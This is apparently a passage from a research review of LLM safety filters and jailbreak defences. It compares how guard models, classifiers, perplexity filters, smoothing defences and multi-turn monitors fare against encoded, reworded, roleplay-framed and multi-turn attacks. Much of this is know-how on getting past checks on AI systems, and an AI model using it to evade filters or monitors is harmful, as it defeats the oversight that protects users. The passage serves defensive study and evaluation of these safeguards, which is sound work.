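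Contamination would be a Goodhart effect on the defender's side. A benchmark score is a proxy for a filter's ability to catch harmful requests that nobody has written yet. Developers competing on the score can raise it by training on the test prompts or on others in the same style. They may do this unknowingly, because public prompts get copied from one training collection to the next. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme this is the causal variant, because the training raises the score without much improving the ability. An operator who picks the top scorer out of ten filters adds a regressional effect, since the winner's score is probably due partly to luck. Attackers benefit even though they did nothing to cause these effects, because a filter with a high public score may be weak against requests unlike those in the benchmark.

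Keeping whole collections of prompts out of training gives a cleaner test. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) did this with 43,523 prompts from nine sources. It focused mainly on classifiers that need little computing power and score a text by how often certain words and strings of characters occur in it, much like the naive Bayes spam filter. The paper measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of blocks that were correct. When training and test prompts came from all nine sources, the best of these classifiers scored within 0.01 of a fine-tuned language model with two billion parameters. When the test prompts came from five sources missing from the training data, every word-frequency classifier scored below 0.43.

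These classifiers also classified 72% of the unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless with high confidence. As with "vi@gra", words that never occurred in training add almost nothing to the score. Three of the five held-out sources are collections that Xin and colleagues used for their undisguised requests, while the training data came largely from collections of jailbreak prompts. The classifiers may have learned to recognize jailbreaks and so missed plain requests for harm.

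### Encoding and normalisation

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, compared 13 guard models and one general model prompted in two ways. They tested 100 unsafe and 100 safe requests, each in plain and altered forms. Llama Guard 3 8B missed one unsafe request in plain form. It missed 20 with the most effective kind of typo for each request, and 30 with the most effective way of disguising the key words. Full ciphers reliably got past every model.

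IBM's Granite Guardian models seemed nearly immune to typos and disguised words, apparently because they had learned to treat unusual spelling as a sign of harm. They often flagged harmless requests too when the spelling was odd. This causes few problems while only attackers write this way, but it penalises people who type badly. A test without altered harmless requests would have ranked these models as the most robust.

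With normalisation, the filter computes *s(n(x))* instead of *s(x)*, where *n* standardises the text. If *n(x′)* equals *n(x)*, the filter gives the disguised request *x′* the same result as the original *x*. The function might replace look-alike characters with ordinary letters, delete invisible characters, or find and decode encoded text. It must also leave ordinary messages unchanged.

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much decoding prompts before classification helps an embedding classifier. An embedding model turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a small classifier scores the list. Without decoding, the classifier caught 7 of 100 encoded harmful prompts, with an average score of 0.09 against a threshold of 0.25. With decoding, it caught all 100, and the average rose to 0.63. The decoding step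 took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

All 100 prompts used the one encoding the step is designed to decode, so the result shows that the decoder works and that the classifier can process its output. It doesn't measure protection against encoding in general. Any four letters or digits in a row satisfy the published rule for spotting encoded text. Most English words meet that condition, so the working version must be stricter or it would flag ordinary prose for decoding.

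A broader form of normalisation has a language model restate the message in plain words before the target model answers it. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tried this with 20 encoded and roleplay prompts on each of two small target models. The number of successful prompts fell from 9 to 1 on Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 10 to 12 on Mistral-7B, an increase that could easily be chance. The average time per prompt on Mistral-7B rose from 4.2 to 7.0 seconds. The defence would help the attacker if the rewriter turned a garbled request into a clear one that the target model then answered, but the study did not test whether this happened.

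Some filters do well on encoded text without a separate decoding step. In tests by Chang and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service and PromptGuard caught none of the prompts in one common encoding, while Llama Guard 4 caught all of them. Llama Guard 4 may have decoded the hidden requests, or it may have learned, like Granite Guardian, to treat any encoded text as suspicious. The study's 1,000 harmless prompts were ordinary instructions and role-plays, so Llama Guard 4's false positive rate of 0.1% does not show which explanation is right.

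Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that capable models can read disguised text in *Same Attack, Different Judge*. They gave six systems 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from a public benchmark. Five were general language models, including GPT-6 Astra, and the sixth was Jev, a commercial product that answers fixed questions with probabilities and writes no text. The systems caught 79% to 89% of the harmful requests in plain form. The study defines the attack success rate as the share of these caught requests that a system lets through once they are disguised. For requests translated into Chinese, the rates for all six systems were between 8% and 14%, too close together to rank the systems. For Jev, the two highest rates among four character-level disguises were 9% and 10%.

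These failure rates are far lower than those for ciphers in the study by Bassani and Sanchez, whose guard models were smaller and mostly from 2023 and 2024. The encodings differ, so the size of the gap isn't meaningful, but its direction is consistent with the theorem of Ball and colleagues about filters much weaker than the model they protect. Encoding is less effective against a filter that can decode what the target model can.

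When Li and colleagues sent the same undisguised requests again, the general models changed between 4.8% and 8.6% of their decisions, and Jev changed 1.0%. A success rate of 8% for a disguise may therefore be partly noise for a general model, but not for Jev. In their first translation test, the success rate was 8% against Jev and 23% to 38% against the others. They then found that the translating model had silently refused 43% of the requests, and the difference disappeared once they had translated every request. The refusals had presumably gone to the filters in place of the requests, so a filter that correctly passed a harmless refusal would have been counted as failing.

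Filtering the answer also helps, as one would expect if the target model replies in plain words. Xin and colleagues tested a method that hides the request as encoded data inside a programming task. With GPT-4o as the target model, Llama Guard flagged 39% of these requests and 85% of the answers, and 13% got past both checks. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 10% of the requests and 59% of the answers, and 41% got past both.

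### Paraphrase and the loss of attack strength

Paraphrase is harder to test than encoding because rewording may change what is being asked, while a decoder can confirm that an encoded request is unchanged. GuardrailAgent, a filter built by Chang and colleagues, first compares a prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and blocks it if it is too similar. Rewording should defeat this check. The filter then uses a language model to compare prompts that pass with summaries of 30 papers on jailbreak strategies. If a prompt passes both checks, a third compares the target model's answer with about 900 answers that earlier jailbreaks produced.

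In one test, researchers took 1,440 jailbreak prompts aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, and used another model to swap in synonyms and bring each prompt's similarity score below the blocking threshold. This worked for 232 prompts. Only 48 of those also passed the second input check, a comparison with known strategies, and only 20 (1.4% of the 1,440) got harmful behaviour from the target model. Without rewording, about 99 prompts (6.9%) had passed both checks and about 71 (4.9%) had succeeded.

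Rewording prompts to get past the filter cut the number of successes by more than two thirds. Part of the drop came from the second check, which caught more prompts than before. The rest came from the target model, where about 71% of the original prompts that passed the input checks succeeded, but only 42% of the reworded ones did. Chang and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak prompt's effect on the target model depends on its particular wording, so changing the words to evade a filter also weakens the effect. The attacker needs a text that scores below *t* and still works on the target model, and the second condition can be harder to meet.

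This result is limited evidence about attackers in general. The rewording targeted only the similarity check and ignored the strategy check and the target model. An attacker allowed two attempts could send both the original prompt and the reworded one, and would do no worse than with the original alone. The experiment also started from prompts that were already jailbreaks, so rewording could remove the special wording they relied on, which a plain request doesn't have. The adaptive test by Xin and colleagues, where the method tried both to pass the filter and to get a harmful answer, showed a much smaller drop, from 97.6% to 88.3%.

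GuardrailAgent did less well against two of the methods that Chang and colleagues tested, in which a language model rewrites a request over several rounds in response to the target model's replies. Depending on the method and target, GuardrailAgent caught 70% to 91% of the resulting prompts, Llama Guard 4 caught 49% to 67%, OpenAI's moderation service 36% to 54%, and PromptGuard 33% to 38%. On jailbreak templates that users pass around unchanged, GuardrailAgent and PromptGuard both caught all of them. A template's wording stays the same, so a filter can recognise one it has encountered before. Stored examples help less with rewritten prompts because these differ from one another.

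### Roleplay and other framing

Niloy and Rahaman tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 250 prompts each. The models had no filter, so the results measure refusal training. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, judged the answers and counted partly harmful ones as successes. Plain harmful requests succeeded 7.7% of the time. Telling the model to adopt an unrestricted persona raised the rate to only 14.0%, while placing the request in a hypothetical, fictional or educational setting raised it to 53.4%. The persona trick is older and better known, and developers have had years to train against it.

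The 53.4% figure is uncertain because most of the answers the judge counted were only partly harmful, nobody has yet properly checked the judge against human labels, and a non-expert's initial review found much less harm. Phi-4 was also one of the seven models tested.

For two of the models, Niloy and Rahaman added a keyword blacklist of nine patterns that match persona instructions, commands to ignore the rules, and signs of encoding. Of 20 roleplay and encoded prompts, the number that succeeded fell from 10 to 7 on Mistral-7B and from 9 to 5 on Llama 3.1 8B. The patterns match only the disguise, so a harmful prompt with a differently worded persona passes. The blacklist blocked none of ten harmless prompts, but ten are too few to show that it rarely blocks harmless requests. A filter that blocked a quarter of all harmless requests would still pass all ten about 6% of the time.

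The blacklist results also depended on a cruder judge, a program that counted an answer as a refusal if it was very short or contained a phrase from a fixed list. The list used straight apostrophes, so the program missed refusals written with curly ones. Across the main experiment, at least 80 of the 472 successes it recorded were refusals. The program made Llama 3.1 8B look much weaker than Llama 3 8B, with attack success rates of 40.8% and 16.8%, but the rates were 18.4% and 17.2% when Phi-4 judged the answers. Because the blacklist test used this program and only 20 prompts per model, its results are too uncertain to compare with those of any other filter.

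Reflex-Guard, an embedding classifier, caught none of 60 harmful prompts that one published method had broken up and set inside harmless-looking templates, such as research or education scenarios. Their average score was 0.05, far below the threshold of 0.25, because the embedding summarises the text as a whole and most of the text was harmless. Ahmed and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.03 catches all 60 with no false positives among 2,000 harmless prompts. This conflicts with their other results, in which about one in twenty of the prompts blocked at the higher threshold was harmless. Lowering the threshold would still block those prompts.

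Guard models can also make the opposite mistake, learning to detect the framing of a request instead of its harm. GuardrailAgent wrongly blocked 1.6% of its 1,000 harmless prompts. One blocked prompt asked the model to act as a travel guide and plan a day in Rome. It resembled an entry in the store of jailbreak prompts that also asked for an itinerary and looks harmless itself. Prompts that people have labelled as jailbreaks will include some ordinary roleplay, and a similarity check then treats similar roleplay as an attack.

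Young's results weaken the argument that framing should affect a separate classifier less than the target model because the classifier does not have to follow the user's instructions. Two of the ten guard models answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of cases, by an automated count. One of them took on the unrestricted persona that the prompt described. Developers usually make guard models by retraining chat models, and the retrained models evidently keep some of their tendency to follow instructions.

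Framing can also change the request itself. Li and colleagues added a sentence to each harmful request that narrowed it to a general explanation of why someone might do such a thing. GPT-6 Astra let through 56% of the requests it had previously blocked, and Jev let through 9%. Li and colleagues point out that passing such a message is not necessarily a mistake, since an answer to the narrower question may do little harm, so the condition *h(x′)* = *h(x)* may not hold. Without the target model's answers, nobody can tell whether GPT-6 Astra wrongly passed harmful requests or Jev was too strict. Jev did block 27% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the general models.

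The same team found a clearer failure on a different task. When they added a sentence to phishing emails saying the emails were training examples, Llama Guard 3 missed 62% of those it had caught before, even though they were just as dangerous to recipients. In another test, a similar sentence made Prompt Guard 2, a classifier trained on planted instructions, flag more attacks. The effect of a frame therefore depends on what a filter has learned to associate with it.

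### What each kind of filter catches, blocks and costs

The figures below come from different tests and do not form a ranking.

| Kind of filter | Disguised requests | Harmless requests blocked | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword patterns (Niloy and Rahaman) | Successes cut from 10 to 7 and from 9 to 5, out of 20 | 0 of 10 | Almost none |
| Word-frequency classifier (Majhi and colleagues) | Strong on respelled text from familiar sources, poor on unfamiliar sources | Barely tested on unfamiliar sources, where 97% of prompts were harmful | 1/45 to 1/80 of the cost of fine-tuned language models |
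| Embedding classifier (Ahmed and colleagues) | 100 of 100 encoded after decoding, 0 of 60 framed | About 5% | Roughly 40 to 70 milliseconds |
| Guard model, Llama Guard 4 (Chang and colleagues) | 69% to 73% caught | 0.1% | 0.03 seconds for an earlier Llama Guard, as measured by Xin and colleagues |
| General model as filter, o3 (Xin and colleagues) | At least 91% caught | 14% | 7 seconds and about one US cent |

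Llama Guard 3 8B's detection rate varies so much with the test prompts that a single figure can badly mislead an operator. It caught 99 of the 100 plain unsafe requests that Bassani and Sanchez used, but about 22% of the harmful prompts in Young's public set. Most of Young's harmful prompts were jailbreak prompts that had circulated online. Some prompts of this type tell a model to drop its rules without requesting anything harmful. Llama Guard's categories cover harmful content, so letting these prompts through may be consistent with its design.

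The studies also define success differently. Xin and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if GPT-4 judged the answer harmful, while Niloy and Rahaman accepted a partly harmful answer. Li and colleagues counted any request that a filter let through, however the target model might have answered. Chang and colleagues counted a prompt as caught if a check flagged either the prompt or the answer, even when the target model would have refused anyway. These choices alone could produce a ten-point difference between two of the studies. Comparisons within a study are more reliable if the sample is large enough. With 100 requests per condition, Li and colleagues could not establish a difference between Jev and two of the general models, even where one rate was 9% and the other 25%.

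Within individual studies, more capable filters generally caught more disguised requests but cost more. GuardrailAgent takes about seven seconds to check a request and nearly four more to check an answer. It costs 0.6 to 0.9 US cents per query, or $6,000 to $9,000 a day for a service with a million daily requests. Word-frequency classifiers cost far less, and the best one tested by Majhi and colleagues beat the fine-tuned two-billion-parameter model by more than 26 points of F1 on respelled text. These classifiers use short strings of characters as well as whole words, and some of those strings survive respelling. They may also have learned the disguises directly, because the respelled collection included a training half.

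Operators can combine different kinds of filter. Majhi and colleagues ran prompts through a keyword filter, then a word-frequency classifier, and sent only the uncertain cases to a small neural model. On familiar prompts, the word-frequency classifier settled 80% of cases at close to its best accuracy, and the combined system cost as little as a fifth as much to run as using the neural model on every prompt. On prompts from unfamiliar sources, the neural model received only about 20% of cases, and F1 rose from 0.435 to 0.573. Most of the harmful prompts never reached the neural model because the word-frequency classifier had already classified them as safe with high confidence.

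## Audits of the assumptions behind each defence

Benchmarks show how many disguised requests get past a defence but seldom show why. Every defence assumes something about attacks, for example that they contain odd strings of characters, and it can fail completely when the assumption is false. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audited six defences. For each one they wrote down the assumption, asked whether a fluent disguised request could satisfy it, predicted the results they would see if it did not, and then took the measurements. They report that they fixed the predictions before looking at the data.

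Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can add these defences without retraining it. Researchers tested most of them mainly on automated attacks, especially suffix attacks, in which a search program finds a near-gibberish string that makes a model answer a harmful request when appended to it. Pratap and colleagues instead used 100 readable prompts from more than 40 public sources, mainly roleplay, hypothetical scenarios and paraphrases, and did not adapt them to any defence. They tested six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The study has 13,800 records, including repeated runs at different settings. Llama Guard 3 8B classified the answers, and three people checked a subset of its classifications.

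With no defence, four of the six models refused every single-turn prompt. Phi-4 answered 24 of the 100 prompts and IBM's Granite 4.1 answered 56, so the mean answer rate across all six models was 13.33%. Any evidence that a defence helps has to come from Phi-4 and Granite 4.1, because the other four models' rates were already zero.

### Defences against added text

SmoothLLM, a defence by Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), relies on attack suffixes being fragile. They found that randomly changing a tenth of a suffix's characters could cut the attack's success rate on two models from 98% and 51% to below 1%. The defence makes several copies of a request, randomly changes characters in each, and has the target model answer them all. A program labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the user receives one of the answers with the majority label.

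Robey and colleagues call a suffix *k-unstable* if the attack fails exactly when at least *k* of its characters change. From *k*, the lengths of the request and suffix, and the share of characters changed, they calculate *α*, the probability that one altered copy fails to draw a harmful answer. With *N* copies, the defence then succeeds with probability

Σ C(*N*, *t*) *α<sup>t</sup>* (1 − *α*)<sup>*N*−*t*</sup>,

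summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*, where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies and *α* = 0.8, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time. With *α* = 0.2 it succeeds only 3.3% of the time, which is worse than sending a single altered copy. The vote amplifies whichever outcome is more common.

A few wrong letters do not change what a story is about, so Pratap and colleagues predicted that *α* would be close to zero for their prompts and that success rates would stay at the undefended level or rise. The mean success rate rose to 15.17%. Granite's rate fell from 56% to 49%, which could easily be chance, while Phi-4's rose from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the stray characters preserve the meaning but disturb the wording that Phi-4 had learned to refuse. The vote may also raise success rates, because it discards the refusals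 whenever most copies draw a harmful answer.

Other evidence on readable attacks is mixed. The original tests of SmoothLLM included an attack that rewrites requests in ordinary language. SmoothLLM halved the attack's success on two models and cut it by a factor of 29 on a third. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, compared results with and without a similar defence on identical prompts. On Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 that refuses relatively little, the defence lowered success from 76% to 54%. On Llama 2, which refuses much more readily, success rose from 42% to 53% on one set of prompts and from 15% to 17% on another, but both rises could be due to chance. Grading errors can also produce an apparent rise. Robey and colleagues found that heavily altered requests often led the model to reply that the question made no sense, and that some judges counted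 this reply as a jailbreak.

Erase-and-Check also assumes that the attacker has added something. The procedure, introduced by Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), runs an ordinary safety filter on the full request. It then removes the last token (a word or piece of a word) and runs the filter again, repeating this until it has removed *d* tokens. If the filter flags any version, the system blocks the request. Appending up to *d* tokens to a harmful request therefore doesn't help an attacker, because the filter also checks the original request. The guarantee is only as good as the filter's accuracy on plain requests, which was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter. With *d* = 20, the procedure passed 97% of harmless requests.

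The guarantee also covers added tokens scattered through a request, but the number of versions the filter has to check grows quickly. For a 50-token request that may include up to three added tokens, the filter has to check 4 versions if the additions are at the end and 20,876 if they may be anywhere.

When a harmful request is told as a story, there is no added string that can be removed to leave the plain request. Pratap and colleagues predicted that erasing more text would make no difference, and that the versions of any one prompt would be judged either all safe or all unsafe. The results matched both predictions. Success was 13.16% whether they removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, and no prompt had some versions judged safe and others unsafe.

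Six hundred fresh answers at each setting would normally give slightly different totals, so the three figures probably come from the same answers. It is also unclear how the misses arose. Pratap and colleagues count 91 missed jailbreaks among 283 records in which every version was unsafe, but Kumar and colleagues' rule blocks a request if even one version is unsafe.

### Defences that rewrite the request

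Self-Denoised Smoothing blanks out some of the tokens in a request, has the target model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over several such reconstructions. It assumes that filling the gaps restores an ordinary request but not an attack. This is plausible for a gibberish suffix, which no model would reproduce from its fragments. In a persona prompt, however, the remaining text largely determines the missing words, so Pratap and colleagues predicted that the model would rebuild the attack and that the results would depend on the model's own tendency to refuse.

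Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM with seven copies and 30% of the tokens blanked out. The mean attack success rate fell to 10.66%, the lowest for any single-turn defence. The rate for Phi-4 rose from 24% to 36%, which could be chance, but the rate for Granite fell from 56% to 28%, which is almost certainly not chance. They describe Phi-4's 14-point rise as the largest single-turn effect in the study, but Granite's fall is twice as large. They attribute Granite's fall to blanks that happened to remove parts of the roleplay. If so, reconstruction sometimes breaks a readable attack, and the assumption is partly true for Granite. The figures exclude 43 of the 600 runs, which ended in errors.

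Semantic Smoothing uses paraphrases, summaries, translations and similar rewrites instead of random noise. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) explains that random characters can garble a harmless request until the model no longer understands it. The defence needs rewrites that keep the meaning of an honest request but break an attack. Pratap and colleagues argue that these requirements contradict each other when the harm lies in the meaning, and they predicted attack success rates at or above the undefended level. The mean attack success rate was 16.00%, with Phi-4 at 32% and Granite at 62.5%. The rates for both models rose, as predicted, but neither rise is large enough to rule out chance.

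A rewrite may preserve a prompt's harmful meaning but remove the wording the attack depends on. When Chang and colleagues reworded jailbreak prompts to get them past a filter, the prompts also became less effective against the target model. That model was smaller and older than those in the audit, so rewriting may weaken attacks on the audited models less, but the fact that a harmful meaning survives does not by itself show that the attack still works.

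### Perplexity

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds hard to predict. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(*x*) = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)),

where the sum runs over all the tokens and *P* is the probability that a reference model assigns to each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. If it gives every token 1/1,000, the perplexity is 1,000. Near-gibberish scores high because nothing in the text makes the next token likely. A fluent story about a crime scores about as low as any other fluent story, since the formula measures how well the words follow from one another and not what they ask for.

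The perplexity filter works well on the attacks it was designed for. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) found that it caught practically every suffix attack on five models. It passed every plainly worded harmful request, because the researchers had set the threshold at the highest perplexity among those requests. It also flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions on average, which they considered too many to block outright. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise describes very good detection of unreadable attacks and poor detection of readable ones. The perplexity filter that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested blocked all 100 prompts with a suffix and none of 100 fluent ones.

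Pratap and colleagues predicted that the perplexity filter would flag almost none of their readable prompts at any threshold. It flagged none in 3,000 records across five thresholds. This is the clearest result in the audit, and it confirms a limit that the filter's designers had already stated.

### Monitoring a whole conversation

A sequential monitor judges the conversation so far after each turn, because someone can split a harmful request into several harmless-looking questions. The published design does not specify how to add up the evidence, so Pratap and colleagues chose a standard statistical method called CUSUM (cumulative sum). Each turn *i* gets a value *ℓ<sub>i</sub>*, which is positive if the turn is more typical of harmful conversations and negative if it is more typical of harmless ones. The running total is

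*G<sub>i</sub>* = max(0, *G*<sub>*i*−1</sub> + *ℓ<sub>i</sub>*),

starting from zero, and the monitor stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 3, turns worth 1.5, 1.2 and 0.8 add up to 3.5 and set off the alarm at the third turn. Four polite questions worth 0.1 each reach only 0.4. CUSUM is provably among the fastest methods for a given rate of false alarms, but only if harmful conversations push the total upwards on average. Pratap and colleagues predicted that conversations made of polite questions would not.

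The test used 6,000 four-turn conversations, 1,000 with each of six models. Of these, 2,526 (42.10%) ended in a harmful answer, and the monitor flagged 306 of those (12.11%). It also flagged 15.1% of the conversations that did not end in a harmful answer. All six models gave harmful answers, including the four that had refused every single-turn prompt. DeepSeek-R1's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% on single-turn prompts to 75.7% in the four-turn conversations.

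The low detection rate supports the prediction, but the other figures are harder to interpret. The 42.10% includes conversations in which the monitor raised an alarm; without them it is 37%. The audit has no multi-turn run without the monitor, so it doesn't show how much the monitor helped. The "false alarms" seem to come from failed attacks, which an operator might still want to stop. Half of the conversations used a keyword scorer and half used a language model, and the published totals combine the two. A different scorer might do much better, since the monitor's designers reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark.

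### How much of the difference is noise

The success rates for single-turn prompts were as follows:

| Defence | Mean of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Highest among the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.33% | 24% | 56% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.17% | 38% | 49% | 4% |
| Erase-and-Check | 13.16% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 10.66% | 36% | 28% | 0% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 16.00% | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% |
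| Perplexity filter | 11.53% | 11% | 52% | 5% |

The last row is a check on the others because its filter flags nothing, which leaves the system unchanged. It should therefore match the undefended row apart from random variation. The means differ by only 1.8 points, but some individual models changed by more, and in opposite directions. Phi-4 fell from 24% to 11%, and Google's Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5%.

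A second test, based on token ratios, may explain part of the fall. Pratap and colleagues mention that it filtered 803 of the 3,000 records even though the perplexity test flagged none. It could not explain a rise, because a filter that only blocks requests cannot make a model answer something it would otherwise refuse. The same is true of Erase-and-Check, yet the success rate against DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% under that defence. Pratap and colleagues report that success rose in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, and treat the rises as harm done by the defences. Five of the 11 involve these two filters, and variation between runs, differences in settings or errors by the judge are more likely causes of those five rises.

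The rise for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM has a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. Across 30 comparisons, chance would produce roughly one such result. Phi-4's fall under the perplexity filter would have a p-value of about 0.02 by the same test. If something other than the defence can shift Phi-4's result by 13 points, a 14-point rise is weak evidence that SmoothLLM makes it less safe.

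Larsen (2025) measured this variation in *The Instability of Safety*. He sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, changing only the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts (refusal, partial answer or full answer) on different runs. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the likeliest word, the verdict varied for 5% to 12% of requests, partly because the judge was inconsistent. Changes in opposite directions cancel in an average, so a success rate over 100 prompts is steadier than the verdict on any one of them. Even if all 100 prompts had the same 24% chance of success, which would make the total as noisy as possible, two runs would differ by 13 or more successes about 4% of the time, so something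 besides random sampling probably changed between the runs.

Several undefended runs would have shown how much the baseline varies. The audit also lacks a test of the same software on suffix attacks, where the assumptions hold and the defences should work. Without such a test, a programming error would look the same as a false assumption. This doubt affects the perplexity result least, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found the same pattern with their own software and included suffix attacks.

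### Literal checks and checks on intent

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, sorted safety checks into four "checkpoints" by whether they apply to the request or the answer, and whether they examine literal wording or intent. They sent 3,312 test cases, each designed to target one checkpoint, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge scored each answer from 0 (full refusal) to 3 (full compliance). The severity-weighted success rate is the average score divided by 3, so three refusals that each reveal a little harmful content count as much as one complete answer.

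Cases that targeted literal checks on the request had a weighted rate of 13%, about the same as undisguised requests. The rate was about 60% for cases that targeted checks on the request's intent, and 72% to 79% for those that targeted the two output checkpoints. Over all cases, 22.6% of the answers complied fully, but the weighted rate was 52.7%, so much of the measured harm came from partial answers.

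The difference between wording and intent fits the audit's results on readable prompts, though here it concerns commercial models and whatever safeguards their companies run. The ranking of input and output checks is much less certain. The cases aimed at output checks also disguised the request's intent, so they tested both at once. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju could not see inside the companies' systems and inferred the checkpoints from behaviour, but a model with refusal training and no filters could produce the same scores. They also did not test whether a separate output filter would have caught the harmful answers. Claude Sonnet 4 was both a target and the judge, although its verdicts agreed with manual labels on 91 of 100 answers.

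They also repeated some of the tests ten times and concluded that safety behaviour is stable, because 91.9% of cases stayed within one level of the four-level scale, though only 48.9% got the same score every time. A shift from refusal to a partial leak counts as stable by this measure but as a changed verdict in Larsen's study, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do.

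### Whether layers fail together

If each defence has its own blind spot, an operator can try to cover it with another. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this as the Swiss cheese model, in which an accident happens only when the holes in all the layers line up. Suppose two layers let through shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of the same harmful requests. The share that gets past both is

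*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ* √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. If each layer misses 10%, both miss 1% of requests when *ρ* is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different safety layers miss the same actions by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. One layer was a keyword filter with 174 patterns, and the others were language models asked to judge the actions. Of the 560 actions that should have been blocked, the keyword filter missed 13.4% and one of the language models missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% were missed by both, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Two language models that each missed 10.5% had a larger overlap, with 5.2%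 of the actions missed by both, compared with the 1.1% expected from independent failures.

Yang uses these figures to calculate the equivalent number of independent layers as ln *P* / ln *g*, where *P* is the share that all the layers miss and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two language models this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. When Yang counted referrals to a human reviewer as misses, pairs of language models scored 1.22 to 1.44, and the keyword filter paired with one language model scored 1.86 to 2.09. Yang cautions that the data do not establish independence. On actions from an unfamiliar field, the keyword filter missed 52.9%, so a layer whose misses differ from those of the other layers can still add little protection. Nobody in these tests was adapting the actions to get past the checks.

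Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attackers. They protected Vicuna-7B with seven safeguards: a perplexity filter, a test for unusual tokens, a guard model, two classifiers that read the target's internal states, a prompt that encourages refusal, and a defence like SmoothLLM. They then used 100 harmful requests to examine, in three ways, whether the safeguards fail together.

The audit first attacked each safeguard separately and checked whether the same harmful requests succeeded against both members of a pair. For pairs without the guard model, the correlations in attack success were between 0.49 and 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair clearly exceeded that. Most of the agreement came from some requests being easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard was in place, rather than from weaknesses the safeguards shared.

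Next they gave every safeguard the same 800 disguised prompts. The perplexity filter and one of the classifiers that read internal states now had a correlation of 1, because neither blocked anything. Four of the seven safeguards passed nearly every prompt to the target unchanged. Combining safeguards with different assumptions adds no protection when a fluent prompt violates all of those assumptions.

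The guard model was the only safeguard that cut the success rate substantially, from 74% to 3%. Another attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, got through 19% of the time despite using a thirtieth of the search effort. The measured overlap between two layers may therefore be quite different under a different attack.

Finally, they attacked the assembled system. With the guard model included, 2% of attempts succeeded, about the same as against the guard model alone. Without it, 57% got past the other six layers. That was lower than the 65% for the best of those six alone, but higher than the 47% of requests that had succeeded against all six when each was attacked separately.

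The layers also interfered with one another on harmless requests. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of 100 requests were refused by at least one of them. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused, because some layers change the prompt or the answer that the others then process.

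## What the number of queries reveals

A success rate leaves out how many attempts each success took. Two filters that both fail on 10% of harmful requests offer very different protection if one fails at the first attempt and the other only after thousands. The number of attempts can also give a clue to why a filter fails. An early set of careful counts comes from spam filtering, where a spammer can open an email account, send test messages to it and check which arrive.

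### Adding innocent words to spam

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many extra words it takes to get a blocked message past a filter. In their attack, the spammer keeps the sales pitch unchanged and adds words common in legitimate mail. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, and tested them on 10,000 later messages to other users. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail. That rate is high, but some of it came from users mislabelling their mail, and filters set to 5% were easier to get past.

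Both filters compute a linear score. Each word has a weight, which is positive if the word is evidence of spam and negative if it is evidence of legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message,

*s(x)* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*,

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the message contains word *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and blocks the message if the total exceeds the threshold. The naive Bayes filter works this way, with the logarithms of its ratios as weights. The other filter, a maximum entropy model, has the same form, but its training sets all the weights together so as to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

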